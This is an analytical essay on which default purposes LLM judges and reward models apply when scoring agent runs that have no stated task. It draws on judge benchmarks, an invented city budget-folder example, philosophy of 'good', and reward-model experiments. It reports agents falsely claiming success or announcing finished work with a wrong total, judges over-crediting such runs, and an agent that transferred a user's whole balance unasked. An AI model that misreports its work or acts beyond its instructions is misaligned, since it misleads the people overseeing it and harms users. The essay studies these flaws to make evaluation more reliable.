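# The purposes language-model judges assume when they score agent runs with no stated task

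## What a judge model does when it scores a run with no task

A judge model is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers prompt to score or compare the outputs of other AI systems. Developers first used judge models on chatbot answers and now also use them to grade agents, which are language models that use tools to open files, run code or click through websites, often for dozens of steps. The judge's prompt normally describes what the agent had to achieve, and the score measures how far the agent got.

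A judge model will generally return a score even when the prompt states no task. The judge's *default purpose* is the goal that best explains its scores in such cases. This definition describes the pattern in the scores, whether or not the model represents a goal internally, and it allows for a judge so erratic that no goal explains much. The four plausible candidates are helpfulness to an imagined user, visible completion of a task, tidy assistant conduct, and stylistic tastes learned from human raters.

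### What goes into the judgement

A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of an agent's work in order: its messages, its tool calls and whatever came back from them. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a test of judges for web-browsing agents, write a run as the sequence

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

where oᵢ is what the agent observed at step i, aᵢ is the action it took and rᵢ is the reasoning it gave for the action. Such records get long. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, built a benchmark from recordings of desktop work, and its median item has 121 steps, each with a screenshot.

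*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary prompted judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being judged, ŷ is the verdict, and C is all the context the developer supplies, such as a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a reference answer. The model needs no special training, and a developer changes the criteria by changing the prompt.

A reward model works differently. Developers train it on examples that people, or other models, have already labelled. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard version: the model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). Its training data are pairs of responses in which a rater chose one over the other, and the training fits the formula

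P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference counts, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Nobody has to write the criteria down, because the model picks them up from the raters' choices. There are hybrids too. The generative reward models that *RightDiff* (2026) describes write out a judgement in words before they commit to a preference.

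When a run has no task, a prompted judge is missing part of C, and the rest of the prompt and the model's own tendencies fill the gap. A reward model is missing x, which was present in every training pair, so its score can depend only on the response. The two kinds of model are less separate than the formulas suggest, because most prompted judges have gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that stage often uses reward models.

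A judge scoring an agent's run nearly always receives the task. All six judging methods in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) take a task instruction and a run, and return success or failure. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) receives the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, a text outline of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. The other inputs vary more. The judge in *APEX-Agents* (2026) receives the task prompt, the agent's output, a log of what the agent changed and one criterion at a time, but not the run itself. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) grades single steps, using only information available to the agent at that point.

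The questions the judge answers also depend on the task. *AgentRewardBench* has three: whether the actions achieved the goal, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped without progress towards the goal. The last two need a goal as much as the first, because "unnecessary" and "progress" have no fixed meaning without one. If a developer deletes the task but keeps those two questions, the judge isn't neutral, because it has to supply a goal itself.

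### Three ways for a task to be missing

The agent may have had no task. In *Read and Ignore*, for example, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders of public-service records and prompts such as "Do what you want." There is then no correct task for the judge to infer, but it still matters whether the judge's prompt discloses this. The sentence "the agent had no assigned task" gives the judge some context, whereas a judge given an empty field may treat the gap as an oversight and guess a task.

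In other cases, the agent had a task but the judge does not see it. The judge's guess about the task can then be right or wrong, and the run may contain clues. For example, if an agent opened a spreadsheet, sorted it by cost and saved the ten cheapest rows, those actions strongly hint at its instructions. The score depends on both the judge's guess about the task and its opinion of how well the agent did, so a low score could come from a bad run or a wrong guess.

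The last possibility is an instruction too vague to fix a goal. Another prompt in *Read and Ignore*, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," identifies the files but doesn't specify the work. Some developers ask the judge to notice this. The prompt in *SeekJudge* (2026) has it rate the goal's ambiguity from 0, for exactly one correct outcome, to 100, for an extremely vague goal with many valid readings. Benchmark builders tend to remove such tasks. For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed tasks with ambiguous descriptions from their file and database set and tasks with subjective elements from their office-software set. That is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but we can learn little about vague instructions from the resulting accuracy figures.

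You et al. argue that a judge confined to x and C falls back on its prior assumptions when a needed fact is absent, and they favour judges that can open files or search for evidence. Such a judge might find a task hidden somewhere in the workspace, but only if someone set one.

### Four runs in a folder of budget proposals

An invented example, loosely modelled on the folders in *Read and Ignore*, makes the candidates easier to tell apart. A city keeps a folder for its participatory budget, the part of its spending that residents propose and vote on. The folder holds the proposals, a register of their costs, the rules and a timetable. Four agents each get access to the folder but no task.

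- Run A leaves a rough note, badly formatted, which points out that two proposals in the register have no cost estimate. The note is correct.
- Run B writes a neat summary of all the proposals and announces that the work is complete. The total cost in the summary is wrong.
- Run C reads the files, changes nothing and ends with a message that it needs an instruction.
- Run D composes a long, polished essay on civic participation. Nobody who works with the folder would get any use from it.

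If the judge's default purpose is *helpfulness to an imagined user*, the score rises with the good that the run would do for a person who appears nowhere in the record, presumably an official who has to get these proposals to a vote. Run A comes first because only it gives that official something new and true. Developers sometimes write this purpose into the prompt. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses an agent judge to decide whether the agent succeeded, and the judge's prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as considerations, which would suit a chatbot's answer just as well. The weakness of this purpose is that the judge has to make up the user, and a different user could change the ranking, since an official who wants nobody to touch the folder would prefer Run C.

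*Visible completion of a task* means that the score rises with signs that the agent began and finished a job, such as a sensibly structured deliverable and a closing message. Run B scores highest, and its wrong total has little effect on its score because a judge would have to add up the register to discover the error. Judges can make a similar mistake when the task is stated. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues report a case in which an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and over-credited the run, meaning that it scored a failed run as a success.

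A judge could also score how the agent worked and give little weight to the result. *Tidy assistant conduct* covers reading before acting, not changing anything without being asked, avoiding repetition, and asking when the instructions don't say what to do next. Run C does all of this and ranks first, although it produces nothing. *MCPEval* (2025) has separate criteria for conduct and completion. One list covers planning, the order of actions and efficiency, and the other covers whether the output meets the requirements and is accurate and useful. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), the judge gives zero to a run with irrelevant or redundant steps, unless the agent had a clear justification for them. This rule defines relevance by the target task, so it would need reinterpretation in the budget folder, which has no stated task.

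The last candidate, *stylistic tastes learned from raters*, fits the definition of a purpose if length, polish and a confident tone best explain the scores, even though nobody would write it down as a goal. In that case, Run D comes first. *RightDiff* describes prompted judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they apply no structured procedure. *BabelJudge* (2026) names a version specific to agents, trajectory-length bias, in which the judge picks the longer run whether or not the extra steps add anything. A taste of this sort should persist when the subject changes, so the long essay should still win if a folder on water quality replaces the budget folder.

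So each purpose ranks a different run first, but it is harder to infer the purpose from the ranking. A judge that ranks Run B first may be rewarding completion, or it may be rewarding helpfulness without having checked the total. A judge that ranks Run C first may be rewarding conduct, or it may have imagined a very cautious official. Separating these explanations requires varying the runs, for instance by correcting the figure in Run B and checking whether the score changes.

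### What depends on the default

In rejection fine-tuning, developers generate many runs and train the agent on those the judge accepts. Even when the task is stated, many of the accepted runs are failures. In *AgentRewardBench*, experts agreed that only 69.8% of the runs accepted by the best judge were successes. When no task is stated, the selection depends on the purpose the judge assumes by default. A judge that favors visible completion keeps Run B, and the next agent learns to write summaries and announce that it has finished, whereas a judge that scores conduct keeps Run C, and the next agent learns to stop and ask. The developer would not have chosen either behavior, though each might suit some employer.

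Scores are also used to rank agents, and there are often too many scores to check by hand. The judge in *APEX-Agents* issued about 125,000 grades on 30,720 runs by eight agents. *AgentRewardBench* gives a small example of a judge ranking two agents wrongly. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, experts gave an agent built on GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and one built on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge put the Qwen agent slightly ahead, at 52.6% against 50.0%. The judge had explicit tasks in that case, whereas a judge without a task can use only its default to rank an agent that tends to produce runs like A against one that tends to produce runs like C.

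A third use is to catch bad behaviour. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that received an ambiguous instruction about a bank transfer, assumed both the amount and the account, and sent the entire balance of $2,350. The judge marked the action as completed but also flagged the run as blind goal-directedness, the paper's term for pressing on with a goal when the agent should have stopped. It could assess conduct separately from completion because its prompt contained the user's instruction and an explanation of what to look for. If the prompt had contained neither, a judge that looks for visible completion by default would have recorded only that the transfer was completed.

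### How direct the evidence is

Most of the evidence on default purposes is indirect, because it comes from judges that scored single answers to visible questions or runs with a stated task. A bias found under those conditions may grow when no task is stated, since the judge has fewer other grounds for its score, but that is an extrapolation. The prompts quoted above show what developers ask judges to reward, so they are also only indirect evidence of what judges reward without such instructions.

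One experiment hid the task from a judge of agent runs. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù and colleagues had people record themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions, then swapped the recordings within each pair to create failures. With the instruction in view, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B reached 77.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and failures) on the harder part of the benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. When it had the screenshots and action log but not the instruction, it called 98.9% of the matched and swapped runs successful.

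This looks like visible completion and is probably the best single piece of evidence for that candidate, but it is thin. The experiment was a control, meant to confirm that the runs alone do not reveal the answer, and the paper describes success as "undefined without the user's request". Every recording showed a person completing a coherent piece of work, so none resembled Run A, C or D. The judge answered yes or no and did not rank the runs. A judge that approves any run without an obvious mistake would have produced the same 98.9%.

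## Three accounts of what such a score could mean

If a judge gives a run 7 out of 10 without knowing the task, one can ask what the run was a good example of. Philosophers have long argued over whether a thing can be good without being a good example of some kind. Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) argues that it cannot.

Geach divided adjectives into two sorts. "Red" is predicative because "this is a red car" splits into "this is a car" and "this is red". If one person can see only that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see only that it is a car, together they can conclude that it is a red car. "Big" is attributive because its standard of size depends on the noun it describes, so a big flea is not a big animal. Geach classed "good" as attributive too. If one person knows that something is good and another knows that it is a car, they cannot conclude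 that it is a good car. When a speaker calls something simply "good", the listener has to take a noun from the context.

Some nouns are too general to give "good" a clear meaning, and Geach's examples are "thing" and "event". Caesar's murder, he wrote, was bad for Caesar as a living creature but a good end for someone who hoped people would worship him as a god, and the killers' act was either good or bad. But he thought it makes no sense to ask whether the murder was a good event. "Run" seems about as empty as "event", since it names a record of what an agent did and leaves open what the agent's actions were for. Geach also considered someone who does not know what hygrometers are for, and so doesn't really know what "a good hygrometer" means but could find out. A judge is in a similar position when the task is hidden from it, but when a run has no task, the judge has nothing to find out.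 On Geach's view, the judge's score for such a run can mean something only if the judge settles on a noun, and the four candidate purposes amount to four choices of noun: good help, a good piece of finished work, good conduct for an assistant, or good writing.

*In defence of good simpliciter* (Cosker-Rowland, 2015) argues that something can be good without being good as a member of some kind. People who say it is good that the Nazis lost the war do not seem to mean that the defeat met some standard for defeats, or only that it was good for particular people. People also disagree about whether democracy has value beyond its benefits to anyone, and if Geach is right, that disagreement is not real. Geach had complained that allowing this sense of "good" would make the word ambiguous. Cosker-Rowland replies that its senses are related, because anything good gives someone a reason to respond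 to it favourably. A good knife gives that reason to people who want a knife, and something good without qualification gives it to everyone. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who shared Geach's view, objected that we do not know what the standard for plain goodness is. Cosker-Rowland answers that people disagree just as much about what makes a good person or a good film, even though those phrases name a kind.

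In *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), Pigden gives the example of a nuclear missile, which can be an excellent missile and still be evil. He defines plain goodness as meeting requirements that the context supplies. Almotahari and Hosein report in *Is anything just plain good?* (2015) that many critics object that Geach's tests show only how people commonly use "good", not whether the plain use is intelligible.

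The critics are probably right that plain goodness makes sense, but this gives little help in scoring the four runs in the budget folder. Cosker-Rowland's clearest cases are friendship, innocent pleasure, beauty and the defeat of the Nazis, and none of them helps to rank a rough but correct note against a neat summary with a wrong total. Pigden's definition needs requirements from the context, which the judge lacks. So a meaningful score needs a standard from somewhere other than the prompt. A language model can also return a number when it has no standard at all, a possibility Geach had no reason to consider.

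### Fixed purpose, inferred purpose, learned features

On the *fixed-purpose* account, the judge applies the same standard to every run. On the *inferred-purpose* account, the judge infers from the run what the agent was probably trying to do and scores the run against that. On the *learned-features* account, training has linked high scores to features such as length, headings and a confident closing message, but no goal connects these features.

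One formula covers both accounts that involve a purpose:

S(τ) = Σ_g w(g|τ) · u_g(τ)

Here τ is the run, g is a purpose, and u_g(τ) is the run's worth under that purpose. The weight w(g|τ) is how much g counts towards the run's score, and the weights add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the four budget runs, with invented values out of 10. Run A is the rough but correct note, B is the neat summary with the wrong total, C is the run that changes nothing and asks for an instruction, and D is the polished essay.

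| Run | User help | Completion | Conduct | Style | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.25 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Run A's 6.0, for instance, is 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 3. With equal weights B overtakes A, and D overtakes C, though the runs are the same as before. The gap between A and B is

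S(A) − S(B) = 5w_help − 4w_completion + w_conduct − 3w_style

so B wins once completion and style together count for enough. A developer who sees B in first place can't conclude that completion dominates the judge's scores, because equal weights already produce that result.

On the fixed-purpose account, the judge weights the possible purposes the same way for every run. The simplest such judge puts all the weight on one purpose, so its scores are a single column of the table. A fixed mixture also counts as one purpose, because the judge holds every run to the same combined standard.

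Under the inferred-purpose account, the weights vary with the run. A judge might assume that each agent was trying to do whatever its run does best, and put all the weight on that. It would then give Run A 8 for help, Run B 9 for completion, Run C 9 for conduct and Run D 9 for style. Run A would do the city the most good but comes last, and a run gets a low score only if it is bad at everything.

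Inference from the run would also explain why the model in *AgentHorizon* approved nearly every recording of a person at work when it could not see the instruction. If the model guessed the instruction from the screenshots, it would often guess the one the person had followed, and then correctly find that the person had followed it. Swapped recordings would pass for the same reason as matched ones. The result therefore supports inference from the run about as well as it supports a fixed preference for visible completion.

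Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) infer purpose more carefully in *Agents and Devices*. In their small grid world, a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. Their program calculates how probable the triangle's path would be if it were heading for each balloon, allowing for some wrong moves, and then uses Bayes' rule to turn those figures into a probability for each goal. If every step of a ten-step path is the single best move towards the red balloon, and only five of the steps are also the single best move towards the blue one, their formula makes red about 61,000 times as probable as blue. The program also considers the possibility that the triangle has no goal and simply reacts to whatever is in front of it. A judge that did the same could conclude that the agent in a no-task run wasn't pursuing anything, whereas the judge in the previous example always finds a purpose.

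If the weights can vary without a rule for setting them, the formula can give Run A any score from 3 to 8 and Run C any score from 1 to 9, so it fits almost any set of scores. The inferred-purpose account can be tested only once someone specifies which clues in a run change the weights, and by how much.

The learned-features account needs a different formula, for example

S(τ) = b₀ + Σ_k b_k · f_k(τ)

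where each f_k is something measurable, such as the number of words or the presence of a closing message, b_k is the number of points it adds, and b₀ is a starting score. The account overlaps with the candidate of stylistic tastes but is broader. A taste for polish is coherent enough to serve as a purpose, which is why the table gives it a column. A judge might also reward long runs, apologies and numbered file names, simply because these were common in the examples that raters preferred. The account suits reward models especially well, since part of their score (the prompt-free reward, which researchers have measured) depends on the response alone.

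Learned features do not rule out a purpose, however. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network that proposes its moves is a long list of numerical weights, and it can play at a high level without searching ahead. Yet saying that it wants to win at Go describes its play far more briefly than listing the weights. A judge's features might similarly match helpfulness, so that helpfulness predicts its scores. The learned-features account is a rival to the other two only if the features do not match any goal.

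### Why scores may not reveal the purpose

If the sixteen values in the table were known, four exact scores would be enough to work out a fixed-purpose judge's weights, because the four equations have only one solution. But nobody knows the values, and the judge may estimate them badly.

Researchers met a similar difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward, and the inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that many reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions, all behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives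 by as much as possible. That rule is sensible, but it comes from the researchers, and the behaviour gives no reason to adopt it.

Scores carry more information than actions, so a judge should be easier to interpret than an agent. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated how much easier, assuming that a run's total is the sum of its step rewards, with later steps counting for less. Even an observer who knows the exact total for every possible run cannot fully recover the step rewards. Suppose one judge awards 3 points when an agent opens the cost register and takes them back at the end, while an otherwise identical judge awards nothing for opening it. Ignoring the discount on later steps, both judges give every run the same total, so the totals cannot show which steps a judge values along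 the way.

Rankings reveal even less, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the order unchanged. A rater who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfectly consistent one. If mistakes become more common as two runs get closer in value, as in the logistic formula for reward models, the error rate shows how far apart the runs are. This depends on the mistakes following that pattern, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their results also assume unlimited data. A finite sample may lack whole kinds of behaviour. For example, if none of the scored runs deletes a file, the scores do not show how the judge would treat a deletion.

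*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) offers a solution for agents whose choices contain a particular mathematical form of randomness. Skalse and colleagues also credit the paper with finding that an agent's behaviour on several tasks leaves less ambiguity about its goal than its behaviour on one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that can remain even when behaviour is observed in more settings. They split a person's behaviour π into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions, so that p(R) = π. Observers see only π. Some planner connects any behaviour to any reward function, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is. So unless an observer assumes something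 about how rational the person is, the behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function.

The same split applies to a judge, with a purpose in place of the reward and competence at applying it in place of the planner. Run B's first place fits a judge that values completion or a careless judge that values helpfulness. It also fits a judge that values unhelpfulness but consistently confuses it with helpfulness. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people in a simplified decision problem, so this extends their result, but the one-line proof works for any rule that turns runs into scores.

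Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response to such a puzzle, does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The simplest explanations include one in which the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless, and one in which the person wants only to perform each action they in fact perform. Another explanation, made by reversing both the reward and the planner, is about as simple as the original. In it, the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always plans backwards. This part of the argument is less secure than the proof because it relies on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and because the claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture with informal support.

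People still make reasonable guesses about what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. For a judge, one such assumption might be that it reads closing messages correctly but does not check arithmetic. Assumptions about a judge's competence are easier to check than assumptions about human rationality, because a developer can ask the model for the total in Run B's summary and see whether it spots the error. A correct answer would not prove that the model checks totals when nobody asks, but a wrong one would make it much more plausible that the judge is helpful but careless.

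### Whether "purpose" only redescribes the scores

The example of a person who wants only to do whatever they do suggests an objection to the idea of a default purpose. Someone could say that the judge's purpose is to give Run A 6.0, Run B 5.3, Run C 4.1 and Run D 4.0. This purpose fits the scores perfectly but doesn't explain them. "Completion" doesn't explain them either if someone chose that label after seeing that Run B came first.

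A stated purpose lets us predict how the judge will score runs it has not yet seen, which the list of four past scores does not. Suppose someone corrects only the total in Run B, raising its value for user help from 3 to 7. A judge with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 should now give it 6.9, ahead of Run A. A judge that scores only visible completion should still give it 9, and one that rewards only headings, length and a closing message should also leave its score unchanged. Tests that distinguish the accounts use differences like these.

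Orseau and colleagues use the same standard to decide whether to describe a system as having goals. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works poorly for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola, while Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it turns on the heating when the room is below 20 degrees" are about equally simple and accurate. Some judges may be borderline in the same way. "It wants finished work" and "it adds points for a closing message" would predict the same scores until someone tested a finished run without a closing message, or an unfinished run with one.

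*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett's view as, roughly, that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that observers can only ask how well that description fits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates the question of which goal a system is pursuing from the question of how far it can be seen as pursuing one. Researchers could therefore find the goal that best describes a judge and still find that it describes the judge poorly. This would happen if helpfulness predicted the judge's new scores better than the other candidate goals did, but barely better than word count did.

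Predicting scores cannot settle every ambiguity about a judge's purpose. A judge that values helpfulness and assesses it correctly gives every possible run the same score as a judge that values unhelpfulness and always assesses it backwards. For most practical uses this does not matter. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about a reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result, and a developer who selects runs by score would keep the same runs with either judge. Ambiguity matters when purposes agree on all the runs scored so far but disagree on new ones. A developer might test a judge on agents that only read and summarise files, find that helpfulness and completion fit its scores equally well, and then use it on agents that can delete files. If an agent deleted records the city still needs and then announced that it had tidied the folder, it would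 score high on visible completion and very low on helpfulness.

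## Experiments that remove the task from a reward model's input

The simplest way to find out how much a reward model's score r(x, y) depends on the prompt x is to delete or replace the prompt and score the same response y again. Researchers have done this with solutions to mathematics problems and replies to chat prompts, which are single answers rather than agent runs.

### Deleting the question from a mathematics problem

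Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models trained to recognise correct solutions. The training examples for such models are labelled right or wrong, instead of recording a rater's choice between two responses, and the score estimates the probability that a solution correctly answers the question. One of the four is an outcome model, which scores the solution as a whole. The other three are process models, which score every step, and Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step. Two of the process models are Skywork-o1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The third and the outcome model are versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

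The questions came from GSM8K, a dataset of school word problems, and from the harder MATH500, OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math datasets. For the first set of tests, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each question. Xu and colleagues scored every solution, altered the input, scored it again and recorded how much the score changed.

Deleting the question changed the scores least. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed them more, and keeping the right question but replacing its numbers with random ones generally changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Among cuts to the solutions, removing the second half usually changed the score more than removing the first half, and removing everything except the final answer changed it most.

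A shift in scores matters in practice only if it changes which solution ranks first. Xu and colleagues therefore ran best-of-N selection, in which a solver writes N solutions to a question and the reward model picks one. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four of the datasets.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 | Llama process model, best of 8 |
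|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of solution cut | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of solution cut | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Questions shuffled | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

The Skywork 1.5B model raised the average from a baseline of 64.4 to 66.5 with the question and 66.1 without it, so it kept about four-fifths of its benefit. With the 7B version, the average was 67.4 with the question and 67.2 without it. These differences are tiny, and the published table has no error margins. On MATH500, the 1.5B model chose slightly better without the question, 86.0% against 85.4%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

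The Llama results are more informative because the solver was a weak 1B model, so selection by the reward model had more room to improve the results. Selection by the outcome model added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. That three-point loss is hard to call "minimal impact", as the paper's abstract does. Shuffling the questions removed the whole benefit and made the outcome model's choices slightly worse than the baseline. These models therefore use the question when they have one, and a wrong question harms their choices more than a missing one.

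### What a solution gives away

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution mostly on whether it is internally consistent and give little weight to whether it answers the question. But a reader can often infer the question from the solution, as with this pupil's answer: "The loaves bring in 12 × 3 = 36 pounds and the cakes bring in 5 × 8 = 40 pounds, so the shop takes 76 pounds." Removing the question might therefore remove very little information, and the reward model could be scoring the solution against a task it had inferred.

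This reading also fits the other results. If the question is changed to say that the shop sold 20 loaves, the pupil's solution becomes wrong, and a good marker should change the score. The large effect of altered numbers is therefore expected if the model compares the solution with the question. Xu and colleagues treat this effect as a preference for consistency. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart here, because a correct solution has to be consistent with its question.

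A third possibility is that the model needs no idea of the task. If the pupil had written 12 × 3 = 38, the mistake would be visible in that line alone. But a model without the question could not detect that the pupil had misread it. If the problem had asked how much more the cakes earned than the loaves, the pupil's working would be flawless but the answer would be wrong. Deleting the question should then hurt the model's performance more when the solver misreads questions more often. The Llama outcome model lost 6.1 points on GSM8K, where the problems are short stories that a weak solver could easily misread, and 2.4 points on MATH500. This fits the explanation, but confirming it would require sorting the solver's mistakes by type.

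Xu and colleagues removed the question and the opening steps separately but never together. If the model can use either one to make up for the other's absence, removing both should reduce performance by much more than the two separate drops combined. Another useful test would be to give the model correct solutions to similar questions, such as the pupil's total when the problem asked for a difference. A model that infers the task from the solution should approve them, as the model in *AgentHorizon* did with swapped recordings when it could not see the instruction.

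Even a clear result would show little about the purpose a reward model assumes by default. These models were trained on mathematics problems, which all share the broad purpose of reaching a correct answer. Deleting the question hides which answer the solver was looking for, but the model would still be likely to score the working for correctness.

### Why a reward model can learn to ignore the prompt

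Chat prompts vary much more in purpose, and chat reward models usually learn from raters' choices through a logistic formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* why training with this formula can succeed even if the reward model ignores the prompt.

Training pushes the reward of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. A particular pair of responses typically appears only once, with one prompt, because there are far more possible responses than any dataset can hold. If raters preferred a careful explanation of compound interest to a curt one, the model can fit that example by learning that careful explanations are better than curt ones. The data doesn't include the same two responses with a prompt asking for a one-line answer, so training doesn't penalize the model for ignoring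 the prompt.

Mao and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores depend on the prompt, using QRM-Llama3-8B and two of the datasets used to train it. For each pair of responses, they calculated the reward gap, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Then they replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset and calculated the gap again. The new gaps centred on the original values, so the model still scored the same response higher by about the same amount, although neither response had anything to do with the new prompt.

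The right size for the gap is less obvious. When both responses are off topic, one could argue for a gap of zero, or for a mild preference for the one that is at least accurate and well written, since a false statement makes a response worse under nearly any prompt. So a gap that remains after the swap may come from either a sensible standard or a superficial one, and the swap alone doesn't show which.

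### Splitting the gap into two parts

Mao and colleagues divide the reward into two parts that add up to the whole. The prompt-free reward r₂ stays the same whatever the prompt, and the prompt-related reward r₁ is the remainder. Since only differences matter in the Bradley-Terry model, they work with gaps:

Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr₂(y₁, y₂)

To find the part of a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt, Mao and colleagues average preference probabilities over many prompts instead of raw rewards. The Bradley-Terry model compares responses to the same prompt and never fixes a common scale between prompts, so raw rewards from different prompts may not be comparable. Probabilities always run from 0 to 1. Mao and colleagues give an example where averaging raw rewards is misleading. Response 1 gets a reward of a million under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, while Response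 2 gets 0 under that rare prompt and 1 under the rest. Response 1 has a far higher average, 1,000 compared with 0.999, even though the model scores Response 2 higher under 99.9% of prompts.

Their derivation treats each preference as the toss of a biased coin, with the gap setting the bias. They require that tosses based on the prompt-related part carry no information about which response the model prefers on average across prompts. A useless split can also satisfy this. If the prompt-related gap is infinitely large and the prompt-free gap infinitely negative, both coins always land the same way and carry no information about anything. To rule that out, they look for the split in which the prompt-related toss is as unpredictable as possible. They prove that the following condition gives such a split:

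average over prompts of σ(Δr − Δr₂) = ½

Subtracting the prompt-free gap should leave the model with no overall preference between the two responses, so any preference that remains has to come from a particular prompt.

A computer can find Δr₂ by binary search, because the left-hand side always falls as Δr₂ rises. For example, if two equally likely prompts have gaps of 3 and 1, and rewards run from 0 to 4, then Δr₂ must lie between −4 and 4, so the search starts at 0.

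- At Δr₂ = 0, σ(3) is 0.953 and σ(1) is 0.731. Their average is 0.842, which is too high, so the answer lies between 0 and 4.
- At Δr₂ = 2, σ(1) is 0.731 and σ(−1) is 0.269. Their average is 0.5.

The prompt-free gap is 2, and the prompt-related parts are +1 under the first prompt and −1 under the second. The model scores the same response higher under both prompts, but the second prompt narrows the gap.

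With two equally likely prompts, the method always gives the midpoint of their gaps, as a plain average would, but with three prompts it can differ from the average. Gaps of 10, 0 and 0 average 3.3, but the prompt-free gap is about 1.1, because σ(10) is already close to 1 and a larger gap under that prompt could hardly raise it.

The prompt-free gap also depends on the weight given to each prompt. In principle, this weight is the probability that the prompt goes with these two responses. Mao and colleagues can calculate it when they have access to the language model that wrote the responses. For other datasets, they give the original prompt a fixed weight and split the rest equally among the substitutes. If the prompt with a gap of 3 is the original and has a weight of 0.9, the prompt-free gap in the example rises from 2 to about 2.8. With a weight of 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free.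 The figure therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of weight, and two studies could report different prompt-free gaps for the same reward model.

The method covers reward models that output a single number. Mao and colleagues leave out generative models, which read the prompt and both responses together and then write a verdict, partly because the order of the responses can change the verdict. They think these models may rely less on preferences that don't depend on the prompt, since they use the underlying language model's ability to understand the whole input. Most judges of agent runs are closer to these generative models.

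### Length as a prompt-free preference

Mao and colleagues checked their split on datasets to which they had added a known bias. They started from SHP, a collection of human preferences between Reddit replies, and trained reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B.

In the first dataset, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training quickly produced a preference for length, which appeared in the prompt-free gap. The gap rose fast for pairs with a longer winner and fell for pairs with a shorter one, so the split had correctly assigned the bias to the prompt-free part of the score. This is the clearest demonstration that a stylistic preference can be in the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt.

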